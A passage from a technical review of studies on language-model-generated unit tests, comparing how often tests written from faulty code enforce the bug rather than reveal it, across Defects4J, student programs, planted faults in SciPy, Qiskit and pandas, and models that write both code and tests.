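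The likely reason is that writing a fault-enforcing test takes some skill. The model has to choose an input that triggers the fault and then work out correctly what the faulty code returns for it. If it gets the return value wrong, it usually writes an invalid test. Reasoning models are better at working out what code returns, and they wrote fewer invalid tests from the faulty code (15%, compared with 18% for the other models). They apparently used this ability to predict the code's behavior without checking whether that behavior was correct.

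The two models tested both with and without reasoning allow a cleaner comparison. Turning reasoning on raised the share of fault-enforcing tests from 3.2% to 3.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 3.6% to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. It also lowered the share of fault-revealing tests written from fixed code by about a third of a percentage point for each model. This suggests that reasoning itself causes part of the problem, though two models are a small sample.

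Huang and colleagues found no strong link between how well a model writes code and how much incorrect code harms its tests. They used older models without this kind of reasoning and measured the gap in performance between two prompts on simple exercises, so their result doesn't directly contradict the claim that better models are easier to mislead. But that claim rests mostly on one experiment with 13 configurations.

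### Judging an assertion beside right and wrong code

To generate a test, a model has to choose both the inputs and the expected results. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, first posted by Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis in 2024, describes a controlled experiment that separates these two abilities. The researchers took tests that EvoSuite had generated for 24 Java projects, showed a model one test with its code, and asked for a one-word answer on whether the assertion was correct.

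The experiment varied the code and the assertion independently. The right code was the original program, and the wrong code was a mutant of it that made the test fail. The right assertion passes on the original program, and the wrong assertion, written by a GPT model, fails on it. The table gives results for prompts that included the whole class and its documentation. The first two columns show the share of right assertions that the model accepted, and the last two show the share of wrong assertions that it rejected.

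| Model | Right assertion, right code | Right assertion, wrong code | Wrong assertion, right code | Wrong assertion, wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 55% | 39% | 81% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44% | 37% | 62% | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 47% | 66% | 78% |
| Codestral | 81% | 72% | 48% | 77% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92% | 65% | Not tested | Not tested |

The main comparison is between the first two columns, where the assertion is right and only the code changes. Every model accepted fewer right assertions when the code contradicted them. GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model, judged right assertions best when the code was also right, but had the largest drop, 27 points. This matches the pattern in test generation. GPT-5-mini still accepted 65% of the right assertions beside wrong code, but the experiment doesn't show whether it recognised the bug or overlooked the one small change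 in the code.

The last column is less informative because the wrong assertions were not designed to match the mutants. Most of them probably contradict both versions of the code, so a model can reject them without knowing the intended behaviour. A harder test would pair each mutant with an assertion that records its faulty output, like "50 gives 5" in the shop example.

The low scores in the first column have another cause. When the researchers asked for explanations, the models' explanations often described an assertion as true but too vague to check anything useful, so the scores reflect judgements of quality as well as correctness. In other cases the explanation was based on the mutated code. One model rejected a correct assertion because the method was "expected" to return −2, a value that came from the mutant.

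Two changes to the prompt only slightly affected GPT-4o-mini's accuracy. The researchers first asked the model to summarize what the method does before giving a verdict, then explicitly warned it that the code might be buggy. It still based its answers mainly on the code.

Descriptive names helped the models more than warnings did. In a second experiment, the researchers took tests written by developers and replaced the descriptive names with meaningless ones, so that a test called `shouldThrowForExistingPath` became `test0` and its variables became `var0` and `var1`. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with the fullest prompt fell from 62.5% to 47.1%, and Codestral's from 88.6% to 84.9%. Models can use descriptive names to work out what the programmer wanted. This matters for tools that use EvoSuite to generate the test prefix and a language model to add the assertion, because EvoSuite's names are almost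 meaningless.

The researchers also compared judging assertions with writing them. On correct code, GPT-4o-mini wrote a passing assertion for 77% of test prefixes but judged only 63% of existing assertions correctly. The other three models showed gaps of 5 to 9 points in the same direction. But a writer can choose something easy to assert, and when the code is correct, a model that predicts what the code does will pass, so these gaps don't show that models are better at finding faults when they write the assertion.

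GPT-4o-mini produced at least one passing assertion for 97% of prefixes when given five attempts at each. But someone still has to pick out that assertion, and if the code is faulty, the assertions that pass when run on it will be the ones that agree with the fault.

The comparison with EvoSuite also assumed that all of the original code was correct, so it doesn't show whether the models' assertions would expose a bug that was already there. For each test prefix where a model had written a passing assertion, the researchers measured the mutation score with the model's assertions and with EvoSuite's. The models scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the largest margin was 2.4 points, for GPT-3.5-turbo (19.9% against 17.6%). The models could also contribute several assertions to a test, which gave them more chances to kill a mutant. At best, their assertions were slightly stronger than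 EvoSuite's recorded outputs for regression testing.

### Replacing the code with a docstring

If warnings don't stop a model from following the code, the obvious alternative is to take the code away. That creates a new problem, because real projects often lack a good description to put in its place. Zhao and colleagues have the model write one, in two steps:

1. The model reads the method and its surroundings and writes a docstring that states what the method is meant to do. The prompt tells it not to quote the code, since the code might be buggy.
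2. The model receives the docstring and the surroundings, without the body of the method, and writes the tests.

The method needs one extra call to the model. Its weakness is that a docstring written from buggy code can carry the bug into the tests, as in the example from Liang and colleagues. To find out which part of the method matters, Zhao and colleagues compared four prompts on the 318 faulty methods. The table shows averages over the 13 configurations. The last two columns give the number of faulty methods for which a model wrote at least one test of that kind.

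| What the model saw when writing tests | Fault-enforcing tests | Fault-revealing tests | Methods with a fault-enforcing test | Methods with a fault-revealing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 3.84% | 2.98% | 62 | 45 |
| Docstring and code | 3.80% | 3.17% | 61 | 52 |
| Neither | 1.62% | 2.52% | 29 | 55 |
| Docstring only | 2.69% | 4.50% | 48 | 73 |

Models found the most bugs when given only the docstring, and every configuration found more bugs this way than from the code. Adding the docstring to the code helped little. This agrees with the earlier finding by Huang and colleagues that even a correct description doesn't stop an incorrect program beside it from misleading a model.

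In the third row, the models had neither the code nor a docstring, only the method's signature and its surroundings. They exposed bugs in 55 methods on average, ten more than when they could read the faulty code, and wrote fault-enforcing tests for fewer than half as many methods. However, many of their tests were useless. Only 57% passed on at least one of the two versions, compared with 81% when the models had the docstring. Without information about a method's behaviour, the tests are guesses, and some happen to match the intended behaviour.

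Zhao and colleagues then strengthened the first step. Before writing the docstring, the model had to look for logical mistakes and missing precautions, such as a check for empty input, and then describe a corrected method. Models without reasoning had to list the problems and fixes explicitly. These changes raised the average number of methods with a fault-revealing test from 73 to 87 and lowered the average number with a fault-enforcing test from 48 to 42. Grok-4 did best, with fault-revealing tests for 113 of the 318 methods.

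One method, which builds the HTML for a tooltip, shows where the improvement comes from. The faulty version inserts the tooltip's text without escaping it (replacing characters, such as quotation marks, that have a special meaning in HTML). The simple prompt produced a docstring that made escaping the caller's responsibility, and the model then wrote three fault-enforcing tests and no fault-revealing ones. The stronger prompt produced a docstring in which the method does the escaping, and the model wrote five fault-revealing tests and no fault-enforcing ones.

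The same search for bugs helped much less when the models could still see the code while writing tests than when the results of the search replaced the code. With the code visible, the models exposed bugs in 54 methods and wrote fault-enforcing tests for 66.

### How often the docstring kept the bug

One of the researchers and an outside annotator independently labelled 636 docstrings, 318 each from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Coder-Plus, the models whose fault-enforcing tests had decreased the most and the least. All the docstrings came from the stronger prompt. The two annotators agreed well and settled their differences by discussion. The table combines the results for both models.

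| The docstring | Docstrings | Led to a fault-revealing test | Led to a fault-enforcing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described the corrected behaviour | 349 | 39% | 7% |
| Kept the bug | 114 | 18% | 41% |
| Did neither | 173 | 18% | 7% |

The problem that Liang and colleagues describe therefore occurred, but in fewer than one in five docstrings. More than half described the corrected behaviour, although the models had seen only the faulty code. Even so, 61% of these correct docstrings didn't lead to any test that revealed the fault, because the model chose inputs that didn't trigger it, gave the wrong expected result, or wrote tests that didn't run.

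These results may be inflated because the models have probably seen Defects4J in training. A model that writes a docstring for `StringUtils.equals` may recall the library's documentation or its later code. Zhao and colleagues argue that a docstring works like a paraphrase, which makes the original tests harder to recall, and that the better results without the code show that the models were working from the docstring. This argument addresses only the second step, writing tests from the docstring. In the first step, a model might still recall what the method is supposed to do, which it couldn't do for a company's private code. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not know enough about specialised or private software to infer its purpose, and that one docstring may leave out information when a method depends heavily on other parts of a program.

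The docstring also helped when the models could revise their tests. For three rounds, Zhao and colleagues returned tests that failed to execute to the models with the error message. On average, this added 36 fault-revealing and 18 fault-enforcing tests when the model worked from the docstring, and 18 fault-revealing and 32 fault-enforcing tests when it worked from the code. A tool that keeps only passing tests would still discard the fault-revealing ones.

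### Correct code and false alarms

A programmer doesn't know in advance whether a method has a bug, so the docstring approach also has to work on correct code. Zhao and colleagues ran it on the fixed versions of the same methods and compared it with the usual prompt, which contains the code.

| Tests for correct code | From the code | From the docstring |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that don't compile | 21.3% | 20.1% |
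| Tests that fail on the correct code | 37.5% | 39.0% |
| Lines covered | 71.5% | 75.1% |
| Branches covered | 66.6% | 69.6% |

The averages are close, but the differences for individual models are larger. The failure rate rose from 31% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and fell from 43% to 36% for Qwen3-Coder-Plus. The second row appears to include tests that don't compile, which would leave about 16% and 19% that compile and then reject a correct method.

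The slightly higher coverage helps with regression testing, but it is little evidence that the tests will find bugs. In a companion study on the same 318 methods, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) found that coverage helped predict which models' tests would catch real bugs when the code in the prompt was correct, but was not a reliable guide when the code was faulty. A fault-enforcing test covers the faulty line just as well as a fault-revealing one. Mutation scores don't help when the code is faulty, because mutation testing starts from tests that pass on the current code, which excludes any test that reveals the bug.

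A developer investigating failing tests would notice the difference most in the number of false alarms per bug found. The next table shows this number for the faulty methods, counting only tests that compile and fail.

| How the model wrote its tests | Fault-revealing | Invalid | Invalid tests for each fault-revealing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the code | 2.98% | 16.4% | 5.5 |
| From the simple docstring | 4.50% | 16.2% | 3.6 |
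| From the docstring after the search for bugs | 4.98% | 18.2% | 3.6 |

Even with the best prompt, most test failures were false alarms, even though every method in this sample had a bug. In an ordinary project, where most methods would be correct, false alarms would make up a larger share of the failures. Hamidi and colleagues, who gave their models the original task descriptions instead of generated docstrings, also concluded that people still have to check the tests' expected results.

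## Faults that generated regression tests miss or lock in

Most failing tests in the docstring experiments were false alarms, so a tool that reported all of them would waste a lot of developers' time. Test generators usually avoid this by running each new test on the current code and keeping it only if it passes. They discard failing tests or send them back to the model for repair.

Keeping only the tests that pass works well when the code is correct, because a failing test is then nearly always a bad test. When the code has a fault, this rule removes the tests that reveal it along with the invalid ones, since both fail. The remaining tests either miss the fault or expect the faulty behavior. A better model doesn't solve this, because the tool would discard its fault-revealing tests too.

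Repairing a failing test can do more damage than rejecting it, because the repair can replace a correct expected result with the one the faulty code produces. Most generators aim for tests that pass, but some tools look for tests that fail on a proposed change, as Meta does in code review.

### Three tools on students' programs

Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, measured what the rule does to real mistakes. They took 287 faulty Python programs that students had written for four assignments in an introductory course, each with a correct reference solution. Every program passed some of the course's tests and failed others. Three tools then wrote tests for each program from scratch:

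- GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, writes tests without running them.
- CoverAgent, from the company Codium, discards tests that fail or add no coverage. It also steers the model away from tests like the ones that failed.
- CoverUp returns failing tests to the model with the details of the failure and asks for a repair.

CoverAgent and CoverUp used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The researchers changed both tools to collect the rejected tests as well, and ran everything on both the student's program and the reference solution.

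| Outcome | Copilot | CoverAgent | CoverUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 194 | 470, all rejected | 400, all rejected |
| Invalid | 66 | 1,296, all rejected | 235, all rejected |
| Weak | 15 | 116 | 29 |
| Fault-enforcing | 12 | 171 | 62 |

The numbers in a column don't always count the same thing. The Copilot figures count finished suites, at most one per program, as do the weak and fault-enforcing figures for the other two tools. Those tools' rejected figures count everything they discarded while producing a suite.

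CoverAgent produced a suite for each of the 287 programs, and 60% of its suites were fault-enforcing. CoverUp produced suites for only 91 programs because its repairs failed on the rest. Of those suites, 68% were fault-enforcing, which is 22% of all programs. A suite fails on the reference solution if even one of its tests does, so a fault-enforcing suite may also contain correct tests.

The rejected tests show that the model wasn't the main problem, because GPT-4o often wrote the right expected result and the tool then discarded the test when the student's program returned something else. Copilot discards no tests, and 68% of its suites revealed the fault while only 4% enforced it. Copilot also has its own prompts and model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discarding tests. The 4% is probably too low, because a suite with both a fault-revealing and a fault-enforcing test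 fails on both programs and counts as invalid. Course exercises are also a favourable setting, because a model can often guess from a function's name what it should do.

The same figures explain why tool builders adopted the rule. About 73% of the tests CoverAgent rejected also failed on the reference solution. A developer who received all the rejected tests would have had to check nearly three useless failures for every useful one, even though every program had a bug.

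Mathews and Nagappan also tried CoverAgent and CoverUp on a few bugs from large projects. From January 2016 to May 2019, the Morse code table in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, lacked the opening dot in the code for the digit 1. Given the faulty table, both tools discarded the tests that encoded a 1. In Django, a web framework, a function crashed on dates that carried a time zone. The tools missed the bug because they reached high coverage and stopped before trying different time zones.

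### 60,780 planted faults

Student exercises are small, and nobody maintains them. Charoosaei and colleagues, whose names for the four outcomes are used throughout these comparisons, studied the same problem in three large Python projects: SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (IBM's quantum computing software) and pandas (data analysis). They worked with pull requests, which are sets of changes that a contributor proposes and the maintainers review before merging.

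They chose 145 merged pull requests whose changes the existing tests didn't fully cover. They treated the merged code as correct and then created faults in three steps:

1. They made mutants of the functions that the pull request had changed. When the changed function was a method of a class, they also mutated the other methods of that class. Each mutation altered one small thing, such as an arithmetic operator, a comparison, a constant or a return value.
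2. They ran the project's own tests on each mutant and discarded it if any test noticed the change. A real fault of that kind would have stopped the pull request.
3. They kept a mutant only if a language model could write a test that detects it within eight attempts.

| | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Mutants | 21,240 | 19,534 | 20,006 |
| Mutants on which the project's tests gave a result | 20,544 | 18,150 | 17,471 |
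| Missed by the project's tests | 8,512 | 8,344 | 14,679 |
| Missed, but detectable by some test | 3,483 | 3,446 | 10,609 |

Both filters affect what the later percentages mean, and none of those percentages applies to programming mistakes in general. The projects' own tests caught 59% of the testable mutants in SciPy and 54% in Qiskit, so the remaining faults are those that a fairly good suite missed. In pandas the tests caught only 16%, so its sample probably includes many crude faults that a stronger suite would have caught.

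The detectability filter removes equivalent mutants, but it also removes real faults that the model couldn't detect, which makes the generated tests look more relevant than they otherwise would. If the 5,029 SciPy mutants it removed had led only to weak or invalid tests, about 7% of the SciPy tests would have been fault-enforcing instead of 17%.

Every test in the study also targets code with a fault in or near it, which isn't true of an ordinary project. To estimate how many wrong tests a project would collect, you would have to multiply the study's percentages by the chance that a merged change contains a fault of this kind, which the study doesn't measure.

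### What the tests did

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2025, acted as a tool that a developer runs on a pull request. It received the code before the change, the code after the change with the planted fault, and the diff, but never the correct version. It had to write a test that passed and covered the changed lines, and it had up to six turns to revise the test after seeing the result of running it.

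Contrary to normal practice, the researchers kept tests that still failed after six turns but covered the right lines, to find out what those tests would have revealed.

| Outcome | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-enforcing | 587 (16.9%) | 281 (8.4%) | 1,614 (16.9%) |
| Fault-revealing | 90 (2.6%) | 81 (2.4%) | 455 (4.8%) |
| Weak | 2,251 (64.6%) | 2,333 (69.5%) | 3,961 (41.4%) |
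| Invalid | 555 (15.9%) | 660 (19.7%) | 3,548 (37.0%) |
| All tests | 3,483 | 3,355 | 9,578 |

There were 3.5 to 6.5 fault-enforcing tests for every fault-revealing one. The exact shares are uncertain because the faults come from a limited number of pull requests, some of which supplied many more faults than others. In SciPy, for example, the 95% interval for the share of fault-enforcing tests is 8% to 26%. It is much more certain that fault-enforcing tests were more common than fault-revealing ones, since their share was larger in 84 of the 99 pull requests where the two shares differed. In 92 of the 145 pull requests, at least one planted fault led to a fault-enforcing test.

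An ordinary tool would have discarded the fault-revealing and invalid tests. Of the remaining tests, 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas would have enforced the fault, and the rest would have been weak. If one in ten merged changes contained a fault like these, very roughly 1% to 3% of the tests such a tool adds would enforce a fault.

The experiment can't show how much of this result comes from the model's tendency to take the code's behaviour as intended and how much from the pressure to make the test pass. Some tests that started out fault-revealing may have become fault-enforcing during the six turns, but the published counts cover only the final version of each test. The 2.4% to 4.8% are therefore what remained after repeated requests for a passing test. On the Defects4J bugs, where the models wrote their tests in one go, fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones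 by only 1.3 to 1. This suggests that the repeated requests matter a good deal, although the language, models and faults also differed. Charoosaei and colleagues recommend repeating the study with a generator that doesn't require tests to pass.

They did rule out another explanation. The model saw both the old and the new code, so it might have written tests for the old behaviour, which a mutation could then happen to restore. This explained only 0.2% of the fault-enforcing tests they could check.

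### Tests that expect an error

One of the fault-enforcing tests comes from a SciPy pull request that extended `pearsonr`, the Pearson correlation function, in release 1.14.0. The planted fault reverses a check for a missing optimizer. The generated test passes only if the default call raises an error.

A made-up function with the same kind of fault shows how this can happen:

```
def fit(data, optimizer=None):
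    if optimizer is not None:    # should be: is None
        optimizer = default_optimizer
    return optimizer(data)
```

A user who calls `fit([1, 2, 3])` should get the default optimizer. Because the check is the wrong way round, the variable stays empty and Python stops with a `TypeError`. A model that tries the call sees the error, and it can make its test pass by requiring that error:

```
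def test_fit_without_optimizer():
    with pytest.raises(TypeError):
        fit([1, 2, 3])
```

The test passes now and will fail as soon as somebody corrects the check. Yet this fault is very easy to find, because even a test that called `fit([1, 2, 3])` with no assertions would have crashed.

Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests, depending on the project, expected an error in this way, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing ones. The model's behaviour is understandable, since many functions are supposed to raise an error when a caller passes bad input. But a tool could flag, for review by a person, any test that expects an error from an ordinary call, which would take much less effort than checking every assertion.

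Removing these tests would not solve the problem, because fault-enforcing tests also outnumbered fault-revealing ones among tests that check something else, such as a value or a type. The ratios were 4.0 to 1 in SciPy, 4.3 to 1 in Qiskit and 2.6 to 1 in pandas.

### After the change is merged

A fault-enforcing test might do little harm if developers soon corrected it, so Charoosaei and colleagues followed each one through the project's later history. At every later pull request, they put the same fault into the newer code and ran the test on that code with and without the fault.

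| Result at the end of the history | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test still enforces the fault | 502 (85.5%) | 231 (82.8%) | 1,467 (90.9%) |
| Developers had rewritten the faulty code | 84 (14.3%) | 48 (17.2%) | 140 (8.7%) |
| The test now reveals the fault | 0 | 0 | 7 (0.4%) |
| The test is now weak | 1 (0.2%) | 0 | 0 |

The researchers followed the tests for a median of four months in SciPy, six in Qiskit and nine in pandas, and through up to 49 later pull requests. The seven pandas tests that eventually revealed their faults did so by accident. In five of them, the fault had replaced the name of a required package with an empty string, and a later version of the surrounding function crashed when it tried to load a package with no name.

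The high survival rates mostly reflect how rarely developers rewrite a given line within a few months. A test doesn't change by itself, and the researchers put the fault back at each step, so a test would normally stop enforcing the fault only if the surrounding code changed. The simulation also has no users, who in a real project might report the bug. A developer would then fix it and discover that the generated test fails.

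The researchers also checked whether the projects' own tests, including tests added later, ever caught the planted faults. These tests eventually caught 36% of the SciPy faults, 6% of the Qiskit faults and 8% of the pandas faults. The rates are low partly because the study used only faults that had already escaped the project's tests once, so they aren't evidence that developers' tests catch few bugs. But once a fault has escaped a suite, the suite seldom catches it in the following months, and the generated test remains the only one that checks the faulty behaviour.

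When a developer's test does fail on the fault, it contradicts the generated test, which has passed since it was added. Someone then has to decide which test is right.

### Many faults at once

Real projects can contain several undiscovered faults, and one fault might interfere with a test that enforces another. Charoosaei and colleagues simulated this by starting at one pull request and stepping through the later ones. At each step they added one randomly chosen fault and the test that enforces it, leaving all earlier faults in place and allowing only one fault per file. They ran 246 simulations, and the largest pools held 21 to 24 faults at once.

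On average, a pool gained about one fault for every two pull requests and ended with 10 to 13 faults. At the end, 83% to 92% of the faults still had a test that enforced them. In 44,974 runs of a test against the fault it enforced, with all the other faults present, the test stopped accepting that fault only 55 times. Two simulations that started from the same Qiskit pull request accounted for 44 of those.

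The projects' own tests caught between 30% and 57% of the accumulated faults in SciPy, 14% to 34% in Qiskit and 21% to 41% in pandas. These are ranges because some tests failed only when all the faults were present, and the researchers couldn't assign those failures to a particular fault.

The researchers call the simulation a deliberately adverse stress test and say that it doesn't model how faults accumulate in practice. To match it, a project would have to merge a fault at about every second change, accept a wrong test each time and fix nothing. The simulation shows only that wrong tests don't expose one another just because there are many of them, as one would expect when the faults are in different files and are mostly unrelated.

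### Tests for a program that has changed

A model doesn't always follow the code it is given. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, made small changes to short Java and Python programs and asked eight models to write tests for the changed versions. The programs came from CodeNet, a large public collection of solutions to programming problems. The models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are more recent than those in most other studies of this kind.

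For each model and language, the researchers collected 100 programs for which the model could write a fully passing test suite. They then made up to 14 changed versions of each program, 22,374 in all. Five kinds of change altered what the program does, for example by swapping a plus for a minus. The other nine didn't affect its behaviour, for example renaming a variable or adding an empty `else` branch. A fresh session of the model received only the changed program and wrote new tests. The model could revise tests that didn't compile, but not tests that failed because of a wrong expected result.

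One of the programs reads a number n, followed by n strings, and prints how many different strings there are. The researchers changed the loop so that it reads only n − 1 strings. The model then wrote a test with ten different strings and an expected output of 10, although the changed program it was given prints 9.

Language models wrote 119,163 tests for programs with altered behaviour, and 23,977 of the tests failed. Of the failing tests, 99% ran the changed line and passed on the original program, so they were checking for the original behaviour, which the models had not seen in that session. Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models rely on patterns from their training data, which contains these programs or very similar ones, and don't follow the logic of the code they receive.

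The researchers treat each change as a new requirement, so they count these tests as errors. If the change had been a bug, the same tests would be fault-revealing, because they fail on the changed program and pass on the original one. On that reading, about 20% of the tests found the bug, compared with 2% to 5% in the study of SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. Several differences could explain the gap:

- The programs were short solutions to public problems, and the models had already shown that they could test the originals correctly.
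- No existing test suite had filtered out the obvious faults.
- The models didn't revise a test when its expected result disagreed with the program.

The models couldn't tell from the code whether the loop to n − 1 was a mistake or a deliberate change. A tool for testing present behaviour and a tool for finding bugs would need opposite answers, and neither can get the right one from the program alone. Haroon and colleagues didn't run the passing tests on the original programs, so their data don't show how many would have enforced the change.

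The drop in pass rates is harder to interpret. The average pass rate fell from 100% on the original programs to 66.5% after changes in behaviour, but it also fell to 78.9% after changes that didn't affect behaviour. Some fall was inevitable because the researchers kept only programs on which the model's first suite passed completely, and a second suite for the same unchanged program would sometimes have done worse. They didn't measure this. Only 20% of the individual tests failed after the changes in behaviour, so the averages probably also count suites that never ran. The difference between 66.5% and 78.9% is a better estimate of the effect of changed behaviour than the full fall from 100%.

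After the programs' behaviour changed, GPT-5 Mini's tests kept a pass rate of 82.9%, while GPT-5.2's fell to 56.2%, although GPT-5.2 had reached the highest line coverage on the original programs. The researchers see this as a sign that GPT-5.2 had memorised more. Memorisation might also make GPT-5.2 better at finding bugs in familiar code.

Haroon and colleagues also compared the new suites with the old ones, counting two tests as the same if they ran the same lines. Only 29% of the tests matched after a change in behaviour. Only 18% matched after a harmless edit, and the new suites covered less code on average. A team that regenerates its tests after every edit would therefore keep replacing most of them and lose the main benefit of a regression test, which comes from running the old test on the new code.

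### What planted faults can show about real bugs

The large experiments rely on mutants because researchers know exactly which version is correct, can easily make thousands of faults, and can place them in code that no public bug collection covers. Haroon and colleagues also point out that models have probably seen real bug fixes and their tests during training.

Mutants differ from real bugs because programmers don't make mistakes by swapping operators at random. The standard mutations produce many simple slips in arithmetic and logic but few faults in the design of an algorithm. None of the mutations that Charoosaei and colleagues used would have produced the bug in `StringUtils.equals`, where the programmer forgot a whole case. A mutant also can't represent a requirement that the programmer misunderstood, and a test written from the code would be most likely to repeat that kind of mistake.

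Charoosaei and colleagues inspected some of their fault-revealing tests by hand and found that many concerned obvious and unrealistic mutations. They conclude that their figures of 2.4% to 4.8% are probably too high for real bugs. It's less clear whether the figures for fault-enforcing tests are too high or too low. A plausible real bug might mislead a model more often than an odd mutation does, but real bugs can also be harder to trigger, and a test that never triggers a bug can't enforce it. The study also used only one model. The researchers suspect that stronger models could write more fault-enforcing tests because they follow instructions more closely, and the results for reasoning models on Defects4J are consistent with this.

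Researchers can also use mutants to rate a test suite by its mutation score. In their companion study on Defects4J, Zhao and colleagues tested how well that score predicts the detection of real bugs. Models wrote tests from the fixed version of each method. The researchers then computed each suite's mutation score and checked whether the suite would catch the real bug. The table gives correlations, where 1 means the score predicts bug detection perfectly and 0 means it gives no information.

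| What the researchers compared | Mutation score and real bugs | Branch coverage and real bugs |
|---|---|---|
| The 13 model configurations with each other | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Random sets of suites from all models together | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Random sets of suites from one model | Below 0.4 | Mostly below 0.2 |

The mutation score is a good guide to which model writes better tests for correct code, but no better than branch coverage, which takes much less computation. It is a poor guide to which of two sets of test suites from the same model will catch more bugs, which is the comparison a developer who has already chosen a tool would want to make. The figure of 0.86 also comes from only 13 points, and two of the models account for two points each.

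The correlation also depends on how the mutation score is defined. Zhao and colleagues got 0.86 by dividing the killed mutants by all the mutants in the method. When they divided by only the mutants the tests reached, the correlation across configurations fell to 0.49, which could be due to chance with so few data points. Dividing by all the mutants lowers a suite's score for code it never runs, where it can't catch bugs.

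Older studies, mostly of tests written by people, had found that the link between mutation scores and real bugs largely disappears when suites have the same number of tests. Zhao and colleagues cut their suites down to 3, 5 or 10 tests each, and the correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.83 across configurations. They attribute the difference to how the suites were built. The older studies drew tests at random from a whole project, so larger suites were better because they contained more tests, whereas a model chooses how many tests to write for each method.

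## One model writing both the program and its tests

In most of the experiments so far, a person or a mutation tool introduced the mistake, and a model then wrote tests for the faulty code. But coding assistants often write both the code and the tests, as when a user asks for a function and then, in the same conversation, for tests of it. If the model misread the request the first time, it may misread it the same way again and write tests that the faulty function passes. Konstantinou and colleagues use the term error propagation for cases where a mistake in the generated program reappears in the generated tests.

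### Tests before or after the program

*On the risk of coding before testing* measured the effect using faulty programs that models had written themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote ten solutions to every problem in HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 harder tasks that often need outside libraries. The researchers discarded programs that crashed or failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, since those faults are easy to find. For each remaining task, they kept the faulty program that failed the fewest tests.

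The models then wrote tests under several conditions. They could repair tests that didn't compile, but not tests that failed on the program, so the setup, unlike most test generators, didn't favor tests that passed. A fault counted as detected if at least one test was fault-revealing.

A model's tests detected about 25% of the faults when it wrote them in a fresh session from the task description alone, and about 14% when it wrote them in the conversation that already contained the faulty program. Both conditions used the same faults because the researchers had pasted the stored program into the conversation as the model's own reply.

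They also tried three ways to get a model to reason more while it could see the code. In the first, the model summarised the code before writing tests. In the second, chain-of-thought prompting, it reasoned about the expected behaviour before writing tests. In the third, chain-of-verification, it drafted tests and then answered questions meant to expose mistakes in them. The table shows how many percentage points lower fault detection was in each condition than with tests written from the description alone.

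| Model | Description and code | Summary first | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-verification | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 |
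| Average | 13.2 | 15.5 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.7 |

The averages in the last row are calculated from the figures above them. The paper's summary gives 13.4 for chain-of-thought and 11.7 for the same conversation, which don't match its results for the individual models, but the difference is too small to matter. None of the prompting methods closed the gap for any model, and chain-of-thought widened it for GPT-4.1-mini. Tests written from both the code and the description detected only about 2 points more faults than tests written from the code alone.

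The researchers found that the number of tests didn't explain the difference, because Claude Haiku 4.5 found more faults with the 4,374 tests it wrote from the description alone than with the 7,789 it wrote using chain-of-verification. Line coverage also varied little, staying between 95% and 99% in nearly every condition. Tests from the description often triggered fewer faults than the others, meaning that they less often used an input on which the faulty program and the reference solution differ. They still detected more faults, which suggests that their expected results were more often correct. Konstantinou and colleagues didn't check the expected results directly, but this explanation agrees with the Defects4J experiments, where a bug in the prompt changed the expected results far more than it changed the choice of inputs.

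When the researchers replaced each MBPP exercise's description with three deliberately vaguer versions, tests written from the vaguer descriptions alone still detected 10.6 to 14.0 percentage points more of the faults than tests written from the original description plus the code. However, the models may have recognised some of these public exercises from a few words.

Starting a new session removes the faulty program from the prompt, but the same model still writes the tests, and in this study it missed three quarters of the faults. The researchers deliberately chose hard faults, so the model would probably catch a larger share of ordinary mistakes. But it had already gone wrong at least once on each of these tasks, and it likely missed some of the faults because it misread the task the same way again, even without the earlier conversation in the prompt.

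### What a passing test is worth

Suppose a model misreads 20 of 100 tasks when it writes the programs and 20 when it writes the tests. If the mistakes are independent, they occur together on about 4 tasks (0.2 × 0.2 × 100), and the tests can expose the other 16 faulty programs. If the model misreads the same 20 tasks both times, the tests expose none of the faulty programs. The tests are right on 80% of tasks in both situations, so you can't judge from their accuracy alone how well they check this model's programs.

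The same reasoning shows how much a pass should raise anyone's confidence. Let a be the share of programs that are correct and m the chance that a faulty program passes the tests. If correct programs always pass, then

P(correct | pass) = a / (a + (1 − a) × m)

If 70% of programs are correct and the tests pass 20% of the faulty ones, a program that passes has a 92% chance of being correct. Konstantinou and colleagues measured pass rates of 75% and 86% for faulty programs, which would make that chance 76% and 73%, slightly above the original 70%. These figures are only illustrations, because ordinary faults would be easier to catch than the ones in their study, and wrong tests would also reject some correct programs.

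Writing more tests helps against slips, such as a miscounted list, because a different test will probably not contain the same slip. It doesn't help against a misreading that all the tests share. Suppose that half of the faulty programs come from a misreading that every test repeats, and that for the other half each test independently misses the fault 80% of the time. The chance that n tests all miss is

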